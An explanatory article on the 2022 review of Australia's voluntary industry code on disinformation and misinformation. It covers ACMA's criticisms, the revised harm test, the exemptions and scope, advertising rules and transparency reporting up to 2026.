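# The 2022 review of Australia's voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation

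## The code before 2022 and how the review was run

The *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* is a voluntary set of commitments by technology companies on how they deal with false and harmful content online. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an industry association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, wrote the code, published it on 22 February 2021 and administers it. By the time DIGI first reviewed it, in 2022, eight companies had signed: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitter and the online marketplace Redbubble. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, oversees the code and reports on it to the government, but has no power to enforce it. A company can leave the code by notifying DIGI.

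### Why the code exists

In 2019 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, finished its Digital Platforms Inquiry, a study of how companies such as Google and Facebook affect consumers, advertisers and the news business. According to a 2020 position paper by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), two of its recommendations were a mandatory code for handling complaints about disinformation and a regulator to monitor misinformation and the quality of news.

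The ACCC deliberately left misinformation, roughly the kind people pass on without meaning harm, out of the mandatory code. Davis, Wilding and Attard (2022) give two reasons in *Review of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, a submission from the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). The ACCC did not want the government deciding which news sources deserve trust. And because its code would carry penalties, it wanted the code to apply only to "serious public detriment".

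In December 2019 the government took a softer approach, asking the major platforms to write one voluntary code that covered both recommendations. ACMA, which oversaw the drafting, then argued for a broad code that included misinformation, set a low threshold for harm, and let each company match its response to the risk. DIGI's 2020 consultation draft covered only disinformation, but the final version also covered misinformation.

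The 2021 code therefore combined ACMA's broad scope with a high threshold similar to the ACCC's. Michael Davis of the UTS centre called this an uneasy combination in an article for UTS (2022) as the review opened, and much of the 2022 debate concerned it. DIGI also drew on the European Union's 2018 code on disinformation. Hurcombe and Meese (2022) compared the two in *Australia's DIGI Code* and found the Australian code an improvement, though its original version had limited accountability measures and notable content exclusions.

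### What the signatories signed

The code has seven objectives, divided into ten outcomes. The objectives are, in order, to provide safeguards against harm from disinformation and misinformation, cut off advertising money for disinformation, protect services against fake accounts and bots, help users judge sources, show who is behind political advertising, support independent research, and publicise what signatories do about disinformation and misinformation.

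The code has only two compulsory commitments. Every signatory must adopt measures to reduce the spread of disinformation and misinformation, and must report on its progress each year. On the nomination form at the back of the code, DIGI had already entered "Yes" beside these two and left the others blank for each company to fill in within three months of signing. A company should briefly explain why it declines any optional commitment, and it has no obligations under those it declines. DIGI (2023) later described published policies and a way for users to report content as mandatory too, which goes further than the 2021 clause on what all signatories must do.

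Even the compulsory part of the code leaves most of the choices to the company. ACMA calls this an outcomes-based code, meaning that it sets the result and lets each company choose the method. The code lists thirteen examples of suitable measures, such as labelling false content, ranking it lower, suspending inauthentic accounts and paying fact-checkers, but a signatory need not adopt any particular one. It also does not have to remove lawful content just because the content is false.

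The code's definitions of misinformation and disinformation differ in how the content spreads. Both require the content to be verifiably false, misleading or deceptive, and its spread to be reasonably likely to cause Harm, which in 2021 meant an "imminent and serious" threat to democratic processes or to public goods such as health.

- **Misinformation** spreads through users, whether or not they intend harm. Someone who shares a post giving the wrong date for an election, believing it to be right, is spreading misinformation.
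- **Disinformation** spreads through inauthentic behaviour. If a network of fake accounts pushes the same wrong date, the post is disinformation.
- **Inauthentic behaviour** covers spam, bots, fake accounts and other deceptive or manipulative ways of spreading content. One operator running hundreds of automated accounts to make a topic look popular is an example, and would be even if every post were true.

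People usually distinguish disinformation from misinformation by intent, and DIGI's own plain-language explanation does the same, according to NGM's *Online disinformation and misinformation*. The code's wording is more practical for a platform, which can find a bot network more easily than it can establish what somebody meant. DIGI made a similar point in 2023, when it asked the government to replace an "intend to deceive" test in a draft bill with one based on behaviour.

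The code also required signatories to set up a complaints facility within six months. DIGI set one up in October 2021, about two months late, along with a complaints sub-committee, an administration sub-committee that included independent members, and an independent reviewer for the annual transparency reports. The facility takes complaints that a company has broken its commitments, but not complaints about individual posts. ACMA (2021) welcomed it but worried, correctly, that DIGI would treat complaints about optional commitments differently from those about compulsory ones. DIGI's process called for prompt investigation of an eligible complaint about a compulsory commitment, while one about an optional commitment went into a database for review, normally every six months.

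### ACMA's 2021 report and the promise of legislation

ACMA gave the government its first assessment of the code in June 2021, only four months after the launch. The public did not see it until 21 March 2022. ACMA's *A report to government on the adequacy of digital platforms' disinformation* was not hostile. ACMA thought the code's principles struck a fair balance between encouraging platforms to act and protecting free expression, and that signatories had, on the whole, met the initial reporting requirements. It did want a lot changed, though:

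- All commitments should apply by default, and a company should opt out only where an outcome had no relevance to its services.
- The definition of harm was too narrow, because it missed slow damage such as the erosion of trust in institutions.
- Private messaging should come within the code, with protections for privacy.
- The treatment of professional news, news aggregators, sponsored content and issues-based advertising needed clearer wording.
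- Signatories should measure their performance against key indicators, with Australian data, instead of mostly listing what they had done.
- The code should include industry-wide frameworks, for example for assessing harm and for dealing with the risks of platform algorithms.

ACMA also asked for legal powers, and the government agreed on the day it released the report. In the media release *New disinformation laws*, Fletcher (2022), then communications minister, promised a bill in the second half of 2022. The bill would let ACMA demand information from platforms. It would also give ACMA reserve powers to register and enforce industry codes, or to write standards itself, if voluntary efforts fell short. The government lost office in May. Its successor took up the idea of stronger powers, but the attempt failed at the end of 2024, according to the UTS Centre for Media Transition (2025). DIGI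 ran its review in mid-2022, when legislation was still a real possibility.

### The review, June to December 2022

The 2021 code called for a review after twelve months and then every two years. DIGI published its discussion paper on 6 June 2022, together with its first annual report on the code. The public had until 18 July to respond.

The paper contained eight questions. Should more kinds of company sign? Should commitments be opt-out? Did the harm definition, the news exemption, the exclusion of private messaging, the approach to issues-based advertising or the treatment of sponsored content need work? And was the code balancing concern about false content against freedom of expression? ACMA (2022), in its submission, noted that all but one of these matched a finding in its own report. DIGI attached seven proposals:

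1. **Covered products:** keep the opt-in rule, but have signatories list the products they cover and reassess their commitments every year.
2. **Harm:** keep the "serious and imminent" test and add a note that harms can accumulate into such a threat.
3. **Professional news:** keep the exemption but limit it to professional news outlets.
4. **News aggregators:** bring them within the code.
5. **Private messaging:** continue to leave it out.
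6. **Political advertising:** make clear that the exemption does not extend to general advocacy on social issues.
7. **Sponsored content:** add a definition, confined to social media.

ACMA's *Digital platforms announce review of disinformation code* (2022) lists three changes to the text that the regulator had asked for: opt-out commitments, a wider definition of harm, and the inclusion of private group messaging. DIGI had rejected all three in the discussion paper, before anyone had made a submission. Sadler quotes its reasons in *Big Tech to review voluntary misinformation code*. DIGI defended the opt-in model by pointing out that five of the eight signatories had already taken on every commitment, and said that flexibility had been key to getting such different companies to sign.

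At least five submissions followed. ACMA and the UTS centre each sent a long one. *Australian Code of Practice on Misinformation and Disinformation* (2022), from the communications consumer body ACCAN, is dated 15 July. Mumbrella's *ABC urges ACMA to continuously drive participation in the misinformation code* describes a submission from the public broadcaster, which wanted ACMA to help identify services that should join the code. The Australian Academy of Technology and Engineering made a joint submission with the Australian Academy of Science, and its page gives the date as 3 August, just over two weeks after the deadline (ATSE, 2022).

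DIGI published its response to the submissions and the revised code in December 2022. By then it had changed its position on the definition of harm, replacing "imminent" with "credible". Sources differ on the publication date, though the difference does not seem to matter. Clause 4.8 of the revised code gives 20 December, while DIGI's 2023 submission to the government and the name of the file that ACMA (2024) links to both give 22 December.

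### The dispute over the review's breadth

ACMA welcomed the review but criticised most of its design. It called the proposed changes "light touch" and said DIGI should have asked the broader question of whether the code was meeting its original objectives. ACMA doubted that it was, because much of what platforms were doing about false content concerned material that the code did not cover. YouTube, for instance, suspended Sky News Australia for a week in August 2021 over COVID-19 misinformation, although the code exempted professional news. ACMA saw little evidence that the code was influencing platforms' decisions.

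DIGI could reply, as ACMA anticipated, that the code sets a minimum and companies are free to do more. The text does describe its contents as minimum commitments. But if companies routinely exceed the minimum for their own reasons, it is hard to tell what the minimum adds, and a review limited to drafting changes could not show this.

DIGI and ACMA disagreed more sharply over governance and reporting, which DIGI left out of the review entirely. DIGI said the October 2021 arrangements had been running for less than a year, too short a time to judge them, and that the next scheduled review, in 2024, would examine them. ACMA called the omission a missed opportunity and said people should have been able to comment on the whole framework.

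DIGI's argument for waiting was reasonable for the complaints facility, which had little record to evaluate. By 2 June 2022 it had received eight complaints, all ineligible because they were about individual pieces of content, and the complaints sub-committee had never had a case to decide. ACMA wondered whether the small number meant that the code was working, that nobody had heard of the facility, or that the eligibility rules were too tight. The argument is weaker for ACMA's other criticisms, which did not depend on a track record. The code had no procedure for its own amendment, and DIGI had changed the text in October 2021 without making clear how it had consulted signatories or reached agreement. Signatories had altered their commitments between one annual report and the next without any clear public notice. Relevant signatories had also promised to convene an annual event on disinformation,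 but ACMA found no mention of one in any of the reports. DIGI could have dealt with these problems in 2022. The wait was longer than promised. DIGI's *Consultation opens on review of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) announced the next review, which included governance, only on 30 September 2025.

The UTS centre also spoke of a missed opportunity, but meant something different. It disclosed that one of its researchers and two members of its advisory board sat on DIGI's complaints sub-committee. Part of the centre's argument concerned the strengthened code that the EU released on 16 June 2022, ten days after DIGI's discussion paper. The EU code set specific reporting requirements for each commitment, with numerical indicators where appropriate, and provided for a permanent taskforce. Davis and colleagues accepted that DIGI could not have used the new code in the paper,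 but thought it would be a waste to ignore it in the revision. That seems fair, since DIGI did not publish its own revised code until six months later, and the European Commission had issued guidance in May 2021 on the direction of the new EU code.

When DIGI asked whether the code got the balance with free expression right, it cited the ACCC's 2019 recommendation that a code cover only disinformation. Davis and colleagues objected that DIGI had left out the context. The ACCC had in mind a mandatory code, driven by complaints and backed by penalties, and its caution about misinformation and its high threshold were both meant for that kind of code. The voluntary code does not require platforms to remove anything for being false. Taking misinformation out of the code would not stop platforms acting against it, but they would no longer have to account for what they did.

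This is probably the best argument about the review's framing, because it explains how the ACCC and ACMA could reasonably make opposite recommendations. It did not settle the matter for DIGI. UTS (2025) reported that the primary question of DIGI's 2025 review was whether to remove misinformation from the code.

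## The harm test and what the code covers

The code covers a false post only if the post appears on a covered service, doesn't belong to an exempt category, and is reasonably likely to cause Harm if it spreads. In 2022 people argued about all three conditions. DIGI loosened the harm test and widened the range of services, but kept the exemption for professional news and the exclusion of private messaging.

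### Harm

The 2021 test required an "imminent and serious" threat, and most of the trouble with it came from the word "imminent". ACMA thought the word was hard to apply in practice, and repeated its 2021 complaint that the test missed harm that builds up slowly, which it called chronic harm. A post giving the wrong polling date on the eve of an election easily meets the test, but ten years of false stories about rigged counts probably don't, at least until a crowd turns up at a counting centre, which is late to start labelling the stories.

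DIGI defended the definition by saying it came from the ACCC's inquiry and by pointing to a practical difficulty. Comms Room's *Voluntary misinformation codes first review launched* quotes DIGI's discussion paper as calling it "extremely difficult" for platforms to foresee when many instances of misinformation on a topic will add up to harm that may be "years or decades away". DIGI therefore proposed keeping both words and adding a note that a serious and imminent threat can include a persistent one created by an accumulation of harms.

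ACMA supported the note but still wanted "imminent" removed. It accepted that long-term harm is hard to predict, but objected to platforms finding potentially harmful false content and then waiting to see what happened. ACMA said platforms already ran monitoring programs to catch emerging harms and had acted in the previous year on falsehoods about vaccine safety, elections and climate change, some of which probably did not meet the code's harm test. UTS Centre for Media Transition (2022) also thought the threshold was too high and the code's scope unnecessarily narrow.

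In December DIGI conceded and dropped the requirement that harm be imminent. Gizmodo Australia reported the new threshold as a "serious and credible" threat, and DIGI added a note excluding harm that a platform could not reasonably foresee. This went further than the June proposal, which would have kept imminence. The new wording also addresses DIGI's own objection better than the old wording did. DIGI was worried about whether platforms could foresee harm, and imminence is a poor test of that because many distant harms are easy to predict.

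Suppose a popular account spends three years telling parents, falsely, that the measles vaccine makes children infertile.

- **2021 test.** In the first year vaccination rates are still high, no outbreak is on the way, and no single post is likely to bring one on soon. The threat is serious but not imminent, so the posts fall outside the code. If an outbreak begins in the third year, the same posts come within it, since a parent who refuses the vaccine now may have a sick child within weeks.
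- **DIGI's June draft.** The platform could add the posts together, but the total would still have to amount to an imminent threat. That might happen only once vaccination had fallen far enough for an outbreak to be close.
- **Revised test.** The date of the outbreak no longer matters. Measles is known to return when vaccination falls, so a platform could find the threat credible, serious and foreseeable in the first year.

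The foreseeability note would matter for a different sort of claim, such as a false rumour about an obscure ingredient that nobody connects with vaccination until a campaign uses the rumour years later.

The change mainly removes the requirement that Harm be imminent, and does less to lower the standard of proof. A signatory still has to find that the measles posts are verifiably false, misleading or deceptive, and that Harm is reasonably likely.

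ACMA (2023) found that the new definition better captured effects that accumulate over time. This is some evidence of improvement, because ACMA had spent two years criticising the old definition. DIGI (2025) also listed the definition among the 2022 improvements when it opened the next review.

One of ACMA's criticisms still applies after the change. ACMA wanted to keep "serious" as the threshold for removing content or banning users, because those measures restrict speech. It saw less need for such a high threshold when a platform only reduces amplification or promotes authoritative sources, and it asked DIGI to rework the definitions to reflect the full range of measures. The revised code still has a single harm test, so a signatory needs the same finding of harm for a label to count as a response to misinformation as it does for a ban. ACMA thought the single test shifted the code's focus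 towards decisions about individual posts, especially removals, and away from the systems that determine how far false content spreads.

### Professional news

The 2021 code exempted news content that came under a published editorial code, except in clear cases of disinformation. A newspaper article containing a false claim was outside the code unless, for example, somebody was using fake accounts to spread it. DIGI reasoned that platforms should not have to moderate material that already has to meet accuracy rules elsewhere. It proposed to keep the exemption but restrict it to professional outlets, with a definition of "news source".

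ACMA wanted the exemption removed altogether. It accepted that platforms should treat news differently from other content, but did not accept that another industry's code relieved them of all responsibility for seriously harmful news on their services. The European Commission had taken the same view when it rejected a media exemption in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, arguing that bad actors would exploit it. ACMA also pointed out that several signatories had already labelled or banned Russian state-affiliated media early in 2022. Sanctions accounted for some of these measures, but ACMA thought the platforms had taken most of them on their own initiative.

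ACMA wanted a tighter definition if DIGI insisted on an exemption. DIGI had modelled its draft on the professional standards test in the news media bargaining code, a mandatory scheme under which news businesses can negotiate payment from platforms. ACMA, which decides which businesses qualify for that scheme, said DIGI had weakened the test in two places. The original requires both established editorial guidelines and editorial independence from the people and organisations an outlet covers. ACMA warned that accepting independence alone could let in any number of bloggers and disreputable "news" sites. DIGI had also dropped the requirement that an outlet's in-house standards be analogous to those in existing Australian industry codes. ACMA was particularly concerned about foreign outlets, because a platform might have no practical way to assess an unfamiliar one.

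DIGI kept the exemption in December and put the definition of a news source in clause 3.7. A partisan website that campaigns against vaccination would be a hard case for any such definition. The site could have editorial independence, because nobody it writes about owns or pays it, and a form for requesting corrections, though it seldom makes any. It would probably fail the bargaining code's test, because a form falls far short of standards comparable to those of a press council or a broadcaster. Under the June draft, as ACMA read it, independence might have been enough to qualify.

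Each signatory applies clause 3.7 for itself. If a signatory accepts the corrections form as evidence of editorial standards, this site gets the exemption. If it looks for rules like those in an established industry code, the site probably doesn't. Independence and a corrections form are easy to check, but they are poor guides to accuracy.

If the site were let in, its article claiming that the measles vaccine causes infertility would be exempt unless it was clearly disinformation. Oddly, a reader who made the same claim in her own post could still be spreading misinformation, and the platform would have commitments about her post but not about the article.

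ACMA's alternative was to drop exemptions and rely on proportionality, the code's principle that a response should match the risk. A platform might then ignore an ordinary newspaper error but act firmly against a site that repeats the same falsehood every week. This seems neater, since the code never requires a platform to remove an article merely for being false. But platforms would have to judge the accuracy of newspapers that already answer to a press council, and DIGI had some reason to avoid that. ACMA also suggested that when a user complains about a news story, the platform could tell them how to complain to the publisher. This smaller step would work with or without the exemption.

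### Private messaging

The 2021 code excluded private messaging, email and services for businesses. Of these, DIGI asked for comment only on messaging, and it proposed no change, mainly on privacy grounds. According to ACMA's summary, DIGI feared that including messaging would mean intrusive surveillance or control of private communications, and that a wider code might give the government new powers over messaging services.

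ACMA agreed that the code should exclude one-to-one messages and small private groups, but wanted it to cover large groups, because a message to a very large group works much like a broadcast. Telegram allowed groups of up to 200,000 people. Misinformation was still a significant concern on services that capped groups at a few hundred, and many people got their news on them. ACMA cited the *Digital News Report: Australia 2022*, which found that 54% of Telegram's Australian users relied on it as a source of news, compared with 40% for WeChat, 25% for WhatsApp and 22% for Facebook Messenger. These are shares of each service's users, so they don't show how much of the population got news this way.

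On surveillance, ACMA replied that platforms were already reducing the risk without reading anybody's messages. They did this by adding friction, which makes a message or link slower or harder to pass on. For example, a service can limit how many chats a user may forward a message to at once. Because the limit applies whatever the message contains, it doesn't interfere with encryption. The EU's 2022 code took this approach, requiring relevant signatories to develop, and report on, features that help users of messaging services identify disinformation and that limit its viral spread. Meta had accepted those commitments for WhatsApp and Messenger.

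This mostly answers DIGI's privacy argument. Some measures, such as labelling individual false messages, may well require a service to know what the messages contain. But signatories to the Australian code choose their own measures, so they would not have had to adopt those. It is also hard to see why Meta could make such a commitment in Europe and not in Australia.

The practical gain would have been smaller than the Telegram example suggests, because the voluntary code bound only its signatories, and neither Telegram nor the company behind WeChat had signed it. The immediate effect would have been on signatories with their own messaging products, especially Meta.

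DIGI left the exclusion of messaging services in place. ACMA was still asking for the code to cover them, according to *The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation needs work*, an item in the newsletter The Sizzle about ACMA's 2023 report.

### Which services the code covers

The 2021 code covered search engines and platforms that host content from users, but two signatories made contributions that did not fit easily within that scope. Apple had joined shortly after the launch with commitments about Apple News, an app that gathers articles from many publishers. The code did not seem to cover the app, which is neither a search engine nor a place where users post. Adobe contributed its work on content provenance and authenticity, meaning tools that help people find out where an image or video came from and whether somebody has altered it.

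DIGI proposed adding news aggregators as a category, which would have covered Apple. ACMA supported this in principle but noted that it would not cover Adobe and would further complicate a framework of inclusions and exemptions that was already hard to follow. ACMA preferred a more flexible model that would admit a wider variety of products. It again cited the EU's 2022 code, whose signatories included advertising organisations, fact-checkers and other non-government bodies as well as platforms. ACMA did not want the Australian code to extend beyond the digital industry, but it wanted companies with new kinds of service to be able to join without the code being redrafted each time.

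The revised clause 4.1 is closer to ACMA's suggestion than to DIGI's own. Whether a service is in scope now depends on risk, and the clause gives examples, including news aggregators and tools for countering disinformation. The code therefore clearly covers Apple's and Adobe's commitments. DIGI also went ahead with its plan for signatories to be more open about which products they had committed to the code. Gizmodo Australia reported that this information would appear in the transparency reports and on DIGI's website.

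The change may matter less for Apple News than it appears to, because an aggregator mainly carries articles from publishers, and articles from professional news sources are exempt unless they are disinformation. That leaves material from outlets that don't qualify as news sources, and any commitments Apple makes about helping readers judge what they see. The effect of including aggregators in clause 4.1 therefore depends heavily on the definition in clause 3.7.

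In 2023, ACMA found that the revised code addressed some pressing issues, but called on the industry to take further steps on the code's scope and ability to adapt quickly to changes in technology and services.

### The 2025 question: should the code cover misinformation at all?

Two years later DIGI asked whether the code should be narrowed to cover only disinformation. The question was part of its second review, which was open for comment from 30 September to 3 November 2025. UTS reported that the discussion paper gave arguments on both sides, but the UTS centre's submission treated the idea as a proposal. *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2025) also treated it as a proposal, strongly opposed it and called for more support for media literacy.

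In support of the change, the paper suggested that deciding whether a post is misinformation is complex and partly subjective, especially in politically contentious areas. This case was stronger because the government had withdrawn its misinformation bill less than a year earlier, after a public fight in which opponents warned of intrusions on free speech. The paper also pointed out that the code applies only to platforms, although the news media, advertisers, influencers and politicians all help to spread misinformation.

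Subjectivity is a problem, but the narrower code would only partly avoid it. Under the code's definitions, disinformation also has to be verifiably false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause Harm. A signatory that found a network of fake accounts would still have to judge whether their posts met both tests. It would make fewer of these judgements, and it would no longer have commitments about people who sincerely believe what they post, which is the change that would attract someone mainly worried about free speech.

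The paper listed three arguments against the change: the difficulty of determining intent, the flexibility of a broad code when the information environment shifts, and the gains in transparency and accountability. The argument about intent is weaker than it sounds, because the code separates disinformation from misinformation mainly by how content spreads. Intent is still relevant, since inauthentic behaviour includes behaviour intended to artificially influence online conversations, and some cases are hard to classify. A Senate committee that examined misinformation about climate change and energy heard concerns about astroturfing, in which organisers pass off a coordinated, well-funded campaign as a grassroots one. If real people post under their own names from a script that someone else paid for, it isn't clear whether their behaviour is inauthentic. The committee concluded in Parliament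 of Australia's *Chapter 9* (March 2026) that the boundary between misinformation and disinformation is neither easy to determine nor important. It made no recommendation about the scope of DIGI's code, although it recorded a strong view that the code let platforms "mark their own homework".

The UTS Centre for Media Transition repeated its 2022 point that platforms would act on some misinformation whatever the code covered, and argued that common industry standards, rather than each company's discretion, should govern how they did so. It added that platforms are not neutral carriers, because misinformation attracts attention and ranking algorithms therefore push it to people who would never have looked for it. It said a code could make companies answer for this without telling them to delete anything. The centre agreed that the media and politicians share the responsibility, but saw no reason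 for platforms to do less. It wanted signatories to form partnerships with outside experts and related industries, as the EU code requires.

The measles example suggests how much the narrower code would leave out. The account belongs to a real person with real followers, so nothing about how its posts spread is inauthentic. The posts came within the code in 2022, when DIGI dropped "imminent" from the harm test, but the narrower code would exclude them however credible and serious the threat. It would also lose much of the benefit of the new harm test, because false beliefs that build up over years often spread through people who hold them. The professional news exemption would have almost no effect, since it already excludes disinformation.

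DIGI had not announced a decision by March 2026. On its review page, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), it said only that submissions had closed and promised updates on the next steps. In June 2026 the regulator's public guidance, ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation*, still described the code as a safeguard against both disinformation and misinformation.

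## Advertising, optional commitments and reporting

### Political and issue advertising

The code exempts political advertising from its commitments on misinformation. ACMA supported this in 2022 because political ads matter to democratic debate and electoral law is a better way to regulate them. The 2021 definition was a problem because it also covered paid ads that "advocate for the outcome of a political campaign concerning a social issue". Read broadly, this could exempt almost any campaigner's ads from the code.

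Under the 2021 wording, a lobby group's paid ad claiming that the measles vaccine makes children infertile could have been exempt as political advertising if it was part of a campaign against vaccination rules at childcare centres. A parent who posted the same claim without paying to promote it would have had no exemption.

DIGI's June draft would have exempted issue ads only if they related to a clear proposal by a parliament to change policy. ACMA liked the aim but found the distinction somewhat arbitrary, since most general advocacy has some kind of political campaign behind it. Its example was an industry association that runs an ad containing climate misinformation before an election. ACMA suggested using the test in electoral law of whether an ad's dominant purpose is to influence how people vote. In federal elections, such ads must also carry an authorisation, which platforms could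 look for.

The December wording is closer to ACMA's suggestion than to DIGI's draft. A campaign on a social issue no longer counts as political advertising unless it is tied to an election, a referendum or a similar official vote. The lobby group's vaccine ad can therefore count as misinformation if it meets the code's tests of falsity and harm. But Objective 5, under which signatories help users find out who is behind political advertising, no longer covers the ad. Signatories may choose to include issue ads in that work.

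ACMA had asked for issue ads to come under Objective 5 as well, and pointed out that Meta already included them in its public ad library. In their first recommendation, the science academies asked DIGI to define issue-based advertising clearly and consider bringing it within the code (ATSE and AAS 2022). The revision went a good way towards that for false content. It left issue ads out of the transparency commitment, which was arguably a mistake, because people usually know what a political party wants, whereas a lobby group with a friendly name may be speaking for an industry.

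ACMA's example of a climate ad is still hard to classify. The ad is tied to the election if the association uses it to attack one party's climate policy in the last week of a campaign. But if the ad repeats a false claim about temperatures that week and names no party, a signatory could reasonably decide either way on whether it is tied to the election.

Election ads remain exempt, but platforms still remove some of them. YouTube took down 12 paid videos from the United Australia Party in late 2021, and in April 2022 Meta and YouTube removed ads from both major parties. ACMA objected that neither company's ad library showed what the ads had contained or which policy they had broken.

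### Sponsored content and advertising money

The review also gave the code a definition of sponsored content, which is roughly a post that a platform is paid to promote. The code treats a platform's financial benefit from content as relevant to how strongly the platform should respond, so one that takes money to spread the vaccine claim has less excuse for inaction than one that merely hosts it.

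DIGI's draft definition covered only social media. ACMA saw no particular logic in that limit and wanted the definition to cover search engines, news aggregators and any other service that receives a benefit for making content more visible. It also raised a problem that a wider definition would not solve. Early in 2022, people linked to the Russian state offered popular TikTok users money to promote the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine. Such deals differ from the paid arrangements the code is meant to cover because the influencer is paid and the platform may get nothing.

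Objective 2, on cutting off advertising money, changed more. In 2021 it applied only to disinformation, which requires inauthentic behaviour, so it did not cover advertising revenue earned by a website whose owner sincerely believed the vaccine claim and published it openly. The revised objective also covers misinformation, and a new clause, 5.15, deals with advertisers who repeatedly spread false content. Being stricter here seems sensible, because a platform can stop paying people or taking their money without deleting what they have said.

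Some evidence supports the attention to advertising. ACMA (2025) found in its consumer research that YouTube users were more likely to see misinformation in ads than users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. The campaign group Reset.Tech Australia summarised its experiments and advocacy from 2023 and 2024 in *Functioning or Failing?* and concluded that platforms' ad approval systems had failed to reduce the risk of spreading misinformation. Neither finding compares the periods before and after the revision, so they don't show whether Objective 2 has helped.

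### Opt-in commitments and complaints

Objectives 2 and 5 are optional, so the advertising changes bind only the companies that accept them. ACMA repeated its 2021 call for an opt-out rule, and the science academies also asked for one. Under this rule, a signatory would have to justify each exception.

DIGI defended the opt-in rule by pointing out that five of the eight signatories had accepted all the commitments anyway. This supports opt-in less than it seems to, because an opt-out rule would have changed nothing for those five. DIGI's case depended on the other three, and ACMA took its remarks about flexibility to suggest that some companies might leave the code if the rule changed.

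Even for those three, the two models differed fairly little. Under the code, companies were already asked to explain briefly why they declined a commitment, and ACMA had found in 2021 that most of these explanations were appropriate. An opt-out model would mainly have raised the standard for explanations and made it clearer that declining was the exception.

DIGI continued to let signatories opt in to commitments beyond the mandatory ones. Signatories now reassess their commitments every year and list the products they cover. ACMA supported both changes but noted that a company might change its commitments or leave the code between annual reports. It suggested that DIGI keep an up-to-date public register of signatories, products and commitments. The Australian Electoral Commission still counts only two mandatory commitments in a factsheet written after the revision.

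The opt-in rule also affects how complaints are handled. An eligible complaint counts as a material breach, which the complaints sub-committee must resolve, only if it concerns a compulsory commitment. DIGI records complaints about optional commitments in a database, as possible signs of a systemic problem. For example, if a signatory has accepted Objective 2 and a user shows that it still pays a site that spreads the vaccine claim, DIGI only records the complaint until a pattern emerges.

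ACMA said that treating breaches of optional commitments more gently made some commitments look inherently more important than others. The distinction is also hard to justify on DIGI's own reasoning. A company can decline an optional commitment, so there seems little reason to be more lenient if it accepts one and then breaches it.

Users complain about individual posts to the platforms themselves, and in 2022 signatories gave no figures on how many reports they received from Australians or how many led to action. UTS Centre for Media Transition (2022) suggested that the code encourage procedures for disputes that continue after a user has flagged a post. In ACMA's 2025 research, 23% of adults had reported their most recent encounter with misinformation to the platform, up from 20% a year earlier. Among those who knew the outcome, the share who were told the content broke no rules fell from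 52% to 30%. Platforms may have been agreeing with users more often, but the figure excludes users who never heard back.

### Lighter reporting for smaller services

By 2022 several companies outside the code, including Snapchat, Reddit, Spotify, Discord, Twitch and Pinterest, had their own rules on misinformation. Some companies that had not signed told ACMA that the reporting duties were onerous and a key reason for staying out. ACMA therefore suggested that the detail required in reports should depend on a platform's size and potential for harm.

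DIGI tied reporting requirements to the size of a signatory's service in clauses 7.3 and 7.4. A signatory whose service has more than one million monthly active users in Australia must publish a transparency report every year. A signatory with a smaller service gives DIGI an initial report and then updates it annually only if something material has changed. DIGI later said it wanted to encourage smaller platforms to adopt the code.

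Signatories don't have to report their user numbers, so ACMA could not easily tell which companies the clauses' lighter duties applied to, according to its third report to the government, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024).

Few companies joined. In 2023 ACMA wrote to ten platforms outside the code to ask about misinformation during that year's referendum on an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice to Parliament and to encourage them to sign. Six replied, and only one of the ten, the live-streaming service Twitch, had joined by September 2024. The other newcomer was Legitimate, which makes an AI tool for journalists. By September 2025 it was no longer on DIGI's list of signatories.

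Twitch's decision to join is also poor evidence that the lighter duties worked. Twitch belongs to Amazon, had already signed the EU's code in 2022, and published a transparency report within months of joining the Australian code. The burden of reporting may have kept some companies out, but reducing it attracted almost no new signatories.

### ACMA's verdicts on the reports, 2023 to 2026

In its second report, in July 2023, ACMA found that the transparency reports were "not working to provide transparency", as quoted in InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'*. In its third, in September 2024, it found little if any improvement in qualitative reporting. Some companies had done useful work on particular events. For instance, Google reported on advertising spending during the Voice referendum, and Meta said its referendum reminders and stickers had reached 12.7 million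 Australians on Facebook. But ACMA found no discernible progress on performance indicators, and little if any data reported consistently enough to compare.

The number of items that platforms removed in Australia for misinformation is a good example. ACMA assembled these figures from the companies' separate reports:

| Service | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91,000 | 9,700 | 350 |
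| TikTok | 15,702 | 28,511 | 20,954 |
| LinkedIn | 5,602 | 1,540 | 1,259 |
| YouTube | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,169 |

The tenfold rise in YouTube's reported removals in 2023 may not reflect stricter enforcement, because Google had begun combining removals for misinformation with those for spam, deceptive practices and scams. It gave no explanation for the change. Meta's figures appeared to cover only harmful health misinformation, so the end of the pandemic may account for much of their fall. TikTok divided its 2022 removals into medical, election and dangerous misinformation, but didn't do so the next year. Without commentary from the companies, readers can't tell whether a fall in removals reflects less misinformation, weaker enforcement or a different way of counting.

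Even the better data was sometimes unclear. ACMA praised Microsoft for reporting the same advertising figures every year and explaining changes. According to ACMA, the number of ads Microsoft rejected in Australia for containing or leading to disinformation rose from 191 million in 2021 to 1.33 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure equals about 50 ads for every person in the country, but Microsoft linked the increase to policies across its whole network. ACMA also had to work out that "appeals overturned" apparently meant appeals that Microsoft had rejected.

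DIGI's independent reviewer had similar complaints. One major signatory kept supplying isolated annual figures, arguing that data for several years would need commentary for context. The reviewer replied that this contradicted the core purpose of the reports.

Because the industry had not produced common measures, ACMA started drafting its own framework in 2024, beginning with Objectives 1 and 3. It hired the consultancy Moonshot to test the draft, and Moonshot concluded that it was essentially infeasible for outsiders to verify the platforms' data or collect their own. This seriously limits any voluntary scheme of this kind, because ACMA would have to take the platforms' figures on trust even if a better template made them neater.

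The fourth report, in September 2025, was slightly more positive. ACMA (2025) found that most signatories had made modest improvements to their Australian data, although support for outside fact-checking appeared to be stalling. Brookes reported in *Big tech’s platform fact checking ‘stalling’ in Australia* that about 3 million fewer pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram carried fact-checkers' warning labels in Australia in 2024.

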